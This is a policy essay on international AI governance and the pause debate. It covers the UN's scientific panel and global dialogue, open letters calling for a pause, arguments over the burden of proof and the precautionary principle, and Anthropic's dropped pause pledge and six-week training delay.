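On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created separate bodies for scientific assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and for political discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for the panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, based on existing research, so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

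The 40 members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* notes that they have three-year terms, must disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, so the panel is not limited to AI researchers. United Nations (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates for the panel.

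The United States objected to how the panel's members were chosen, and its representative complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had done it. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer also reports the Secretary-General's reply that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates. More broadly, the US did not want to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel's non-prescriptive mandate partly addresses that concern, but a scientific summary can still influence policy through the questions it presents as important.

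The Dialogue is where governments and other interested parties respond. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, when the panel presented its preliminary report, and it will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the programme combined high-level sessions for governments with exchanges open to other stakeholders. Fudan University describes the two as complementary, with the panel providing a factual baseline that all countries can use and the Dialogue providing a place to discuss policy.

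Separating the panel from the Dialogue resembles Jeffrey's division of labour between scientists and decision-makers. It has a clear advantage over the EU's expert group, because a company or government can object to a finding in the Dialogue but has no seat on the panel from which to delete wording it dislikes. The panel's independence is also easier to check, because outsiders can compare its findings with what governments later said about them.

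Funtowicz and Ravetz would object that stakeholders receive the evidence only after the experts have finished assessing it. Network defenders or laboratory staff might notice that the panel had relied on a poor proxy, but their comments would arrive too late for that year's report. The panel also works from existing research, so any gap that developers leave by not studying a harm will also appear in its report.

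According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the panel will also give updates on its work up to twice a year and hear views on it, which could narrow the separation. If the panel held those sessions while it was still choosing its questions, and published replies to the main criticisms, outsiders could influence the evidence without controlling the findings.

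The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's plan to connect local discussions to global forums. The campaign argues that governance without public participation will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash, which combines the arguments from rights and acceptance. If its assemblies reported only to the Dialogue, they would add preferences to a body that already collects them. Sending some of the assemblies' questions to the panel would also test the argument from knowledge.

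## Evidence and the burden of proof in the pause debates

UN panels and citizens' assemblies work slowly, and some people think AI developers should pause until this work catches up. The dispute is largely about the burden of proof, meaning whether developers must show that their next models are safe or critics must show that the models are dangerous.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

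In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

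No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. The letter probably helped bring existential risk from AI to governments' attention, though nobody can say how much. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the White House and Downing Street were discussing it before the UK held its AI Safety Summit that November.

The same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but AI companies continued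 to build more capable models.

The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause, while the 2025 statement required scientific agreement and public support before the ban could end. The ban would therefore last as long as scientists disagreed, which puts the burden of proof entirely on the developers. Requiring public support is close to what Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted, because it gives non-experts a say of their own instead of asking them to endorse the scientists' answer.

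In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. People can agree to develop these tools without agreeing on when to use them, which may explain why so many employees could sign.

### The argument for a pause

The case for pausing has five premises:

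1. Developers may soon build AI that nobody can reliably control. (Factual)
2. Losing control of such AI could kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless. (Factual)
3. At the present pace, safety measures will not be good enough in time. (Mixed, because "good enough" depends on how much risk people will tolerate)
4. A pause would buy time, and people would use it to reduce the risk. (Factual)
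5. Postponing large benefits is better than running a risk of this size. (Evaluative)

Most public argument concerns the first two premises, on which forecasters still disagree widely. The fourth gets less attention, although a pause in which nobody made progress on safety would only postpone the danger. Supporters also disagree about how much time they need. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The six months proposed in the 2023 letter is far shorter than that.

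### The argument against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons that Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* can be set out as another five premises:

1. Some capable developers would ignore a pause. (Factual)
2. It would be worse if those developers, especially ones in authoritarian states, built advanced AI first. (Mixed)
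3. A pause would postpone great benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. (Factual)
4. Careful developers can make the risks very small. (Mixed, because it matters how small is small enough)
5. Accepting the remaining risk is better than losing those benefits or letting others go first. (Evaluative)

Other opponents argue that a pause would itself be dangerous. *AI pause will likely backfire* claims that a pause would make sudden jumps in ability more likely, and that nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps.

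The premises about rivals make a much stronger case against one company stopping alone than against everyone stopping. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when only its rivals do, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But an agreed pause that raised the chance to 85% would be better than either.

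Lifland would try for that option by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In an earlier post, *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a purely domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That weakens the premise about authoritarian states but does not refute it, since China has capable researchers of its own.

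Amodei's argument depends mostly on his fourth premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this premise rather than arguing for it. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Someone who had read all the evidence and was still undecided would keep building under that rule but stop under the 2025 statement. Two people can therefore agree about every fact in both lists, including how little anyone knows, and still disagree about a pause because they start from different defaults.

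### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures they take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, the harm may come too quickly for them to prepare.

Waiting for scientists to agree can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the earth, perhaps 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI also changes while researchers study it. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow software developers down slightly. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the tools had improved so much that the experiment no longer worked, because participants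 dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce evidence. Requiring developers to report incidents is useful even if the risk turns out to be small. A long worldwide pause is the hard case, because it is expensive and would stop researchers from learning how more capable models behave.

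### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should rely on credible evidence and speed up its production. Bommasani sets a higher standard in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The paper defines rigorous evidence as the product of transparent, replicable and sound methods, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts as such evidence accumulates. Bommasani accepts that both often emerge slowly, but fears that policy-makers will otherwise decide without consulting scientists.

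Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can more easily document harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and companies choose which of their findings to disclose. The three also pointed out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for better evidence to delay regulation. They proposed 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study AI risks.

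Both groups want governments to make companies disclose more and to support independent research, and neither argues for ignoring evidence. They differ over what to do before better evidence is available. Casper and colleagues argue that evidence is missing partly because regulation is weak, so regulators cannot sensibly wait for it before they start. This argument is convincing for disclosure rules, since a company that controls the evidence should not benefit from its absence. It is less convincing for a pause, which needs a reason beyond the usefulness of learning more.

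Consensus is an even more demanding test than evidence. Bommasani found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, create one. The UN's scientific panel has since begun to document where scientists agree. But requiring consensus favours the status quo, because a small group of dissenters can prevent change. They can keep a ban on superintelligence in place if it lasts until scientists reach a consensus on safety, or block regulation if it has to wait for a consensus on danger.

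### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, a rule for acting under uncertainty, has weaker and stronger versions. The weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out requiring proof before any action, but does not specify which measures are worth their cost. The strong version requires whoever proposes a risky activity to show first that it is safe. The 2025 statement applies this version to superintelligence.

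Price defends an uneven burden of proof with the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals. The engineers later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove a launch safe.

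Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The sceptical forecasters put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, which is 12,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is per flight and the second covers most of a century, but it supports Price's conclusion that nobody should dismiss the subject.

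Taking a risk seriously is very different from stopping the activity, though. If developers had to show that the chance of catastrophe was below one in ten million before building AI, they could not do so by testing. They would need about 30 million independent trials without a catastrophe, and one failure could kill everyone. Supporters of a rule that no evidence could satisfy should defend it as a permanent ban.

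The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle also contradicts itself, because precautions carry risks too. If a pause might let an authoritarian state build superintelligence first, the principle forbids pausing until someone shows that pausing is safe. Supporters can reply that the two dangers are not equally likely or equally bad. That may be true, but they are then comparing risks rather than relying on a general rule about who has to prove what.

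The precautionary principle is a guide to acting while the facts are uncertain, whereas post-normal science concerns how to judge the evidence and who should take part. The two are often grouped together, and Ravetz combined them in the title of a 2004 paper, *The Post-Normal Science of Precaution*. However, an extended peer community could examine the case for precaution and reject it, for example because some members were patients who wanted new treatments sooner.

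### The victims of delay

One objection to a pause is that people will die waiting for advances that AI could have brought sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A neutral regulator would count such deaths as well as the possible victims of AI.

A rough calculation shows how much this objection can establish. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 20 million of those deaths, so that a one-year delay costs 20 million lives. Extinction would kill eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

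20 million / 8 billion = 0.25%

or a quarter of a percentage point. For someone who puts the whole risk at 0.12%, even a pause that removed all of it would cost more lives than it saved. For someone who puts it at 20%, a pause that brought it down to 19.7% would be worthwhile. Both have counted the victims of delay in full. They disagree because of their estimates of the danger, and anyone who also counts future generations will accept a longer delay for a smaller gain in safety.

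A common argument for a pause is that a government can end one that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo extinction. This is a good reason to prefer delay when the estimated risks of pausing and continuing are close. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) disputes that a pause is reversible. wolajacy argues that investment drives AI progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably frighten investors away and might mean that superintelligence never arrives. wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

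The worry that a pause would drive investors away has some basis, because investors deserted AI during earlier slumps. But AI now earns far more from ordinary customers than it did then, and a pause on training new models would leave those customers in place. The worry is also much weaker for a delay of weeks or months than for an open-ended ban.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic originally promised, though indirectly, to pause if its safeguards were not ready, which put the burden of proof on the company. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

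The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

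Anthropic's reason is serious, but the company could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not stop. A pledge is meant to hold even when the company later wants to abandon it, so one that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little to rely on.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) "yet races to build it first", and that the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

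The statement's signers include Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'*, accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible. They cannot all want a pause, and the statement does not call for one. Its charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is factual and well supported. The judgement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is only partly factual, and the statement gives no standard of safety for comparing the company with its rivals.

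Amodei argues in his defence that a responsible company at the front can lead others to adopt better practices, partly because rivals want to hire the same people. He calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether the good effect outweighs the bad one is a factual question, but nobody has made the measurements needed to answer it.

### The six-week delay

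On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay was a precaution, because the company held back before anyone had shown that going ahead was dangerous. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to do so.

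Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In the model, Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits, and AI does a growing share of AI research, so when dangerous capabilities arrive depends more on the pace of that research than on when one run begins. If Anthropic had also stopped its research, the estimated postponement would have been longer.

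Researchers have made similar estimates for other measures. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting how much computing power companies may spend on making models more capable.

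| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run begins six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after training each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after training each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) | About a year |

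These figures are less exact than they look, because they come from models of events that have never happened and nobody can check them against experience. Lifland stresses that his estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. The ranking is more believable than any single number, because a rule that applies to every new AI model should slow research more than a single delayed start.

The small estimate also weakens the objection about victims. If the delay holds back AI's abilities by only two or three days, it holds back new cures by about as little. A critic cannot consistently argue that the delay is too short to matter and also that it is cruel to the people who need those cures.

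If the model's estimate is right, the six-week pause postponed dangerous AI by only two to three days. That does not necessarily make the pause a failure, because Anthropic's stated aim was to protect and align the next model better, and six weeks may be long enough to fix particular security weaknesses. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was long enough, because Amodei's announcement does not say what standard the company had failed to meet. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause, but the dismissals at OpenAI make that a weak safeguard.

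For people who want a full stop, even a real delay is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. The comparison works if everyone is in one car, but Amodei thinks there are several, and that stopping Anthropic's would not stop the others.

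### Uncertainty as an excuse

Both sides can misuse uncertainty. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", since doubt about the evidence on smoking was enough to hold off regulation. An AI company can do the same by answering every worrying result with a call for more research. If nobody can rule out a catastrophe, a campaigner can present almost any restriction as prudent, and an accelerationist can claim just as easily that nobody can rule out a disaster caused by delay.

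Anna Wesselink and Robert Hoppe made a related criticism in *If Post-Normal Science Is the Solution, What Is the Problem?* (2011). They saw post-normal science as a form of activist environmental science whose supporters wanted to change policy but had no adequate account of how politics works. The criticism applies to AI, where many of the researchers who assess the risks also sign statements about what governments should do. Signing does not make their evidence wrong, but readers should be able to distinguish a scientist's findings from their political preferences. Funtowicz and Ravetz make this harder by saying that nobody can realistically separate facts from values.

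Looser standards of evidence would also affect policy well beyond AI. Planned Obsolescence, whose author is very worried about AI, argues that letting governments act on weaker science would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than well-designed AI rules. That is a good reason to keep the general standard and argue for a specific exception for AI, based on how fast it is advancing and how much harm it could do.

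One way to detect misuse is to ask whether people hold their own premises to the standard they demand of others. Opponents of a pause who want proof of catastrophe should offer comparable evidence that a pause would let China win or cause an AI slump. Supporters who want proof of safety should show that people would use the extra time well. For now, all of these claims rest mostly on informed guesswork.

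### The decision in January

A post-normal approach would change Anthropic's decision to resume training more than it would change the wider debate. Before January, the company would publish its own standard for security and alignment, leaving out details that would help a thief. Embedded evaluators and experienced network defenders would judge whether the evidence met that standard, and Anthropic would publish their disagreements. If the evidence fell short, the delay would continue. The approach can produce a decision on this narrow question, provided the company agrees in advance to accept the answer.

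Post-normal science cannot settle whether the whole industry should pause. Pedigree ratings would show that the factual premises on both sides are weak, and wider participation would show how people value the benefits and the risks. But participants who disagree about how much to give up to avoid a given harm would still want different policies, so some body with legitimate authority, most plausibly a legislature, has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

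The wording of a law can assign the burden of proof almost unnoticed. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". The natural reading is that the government must prove the danger, so a developer may proceed if the evidence is unclear. A law that required companies to show that the risk was acceptable before training such models would use the same tests and experts, but unclear evidence would stop the developer.
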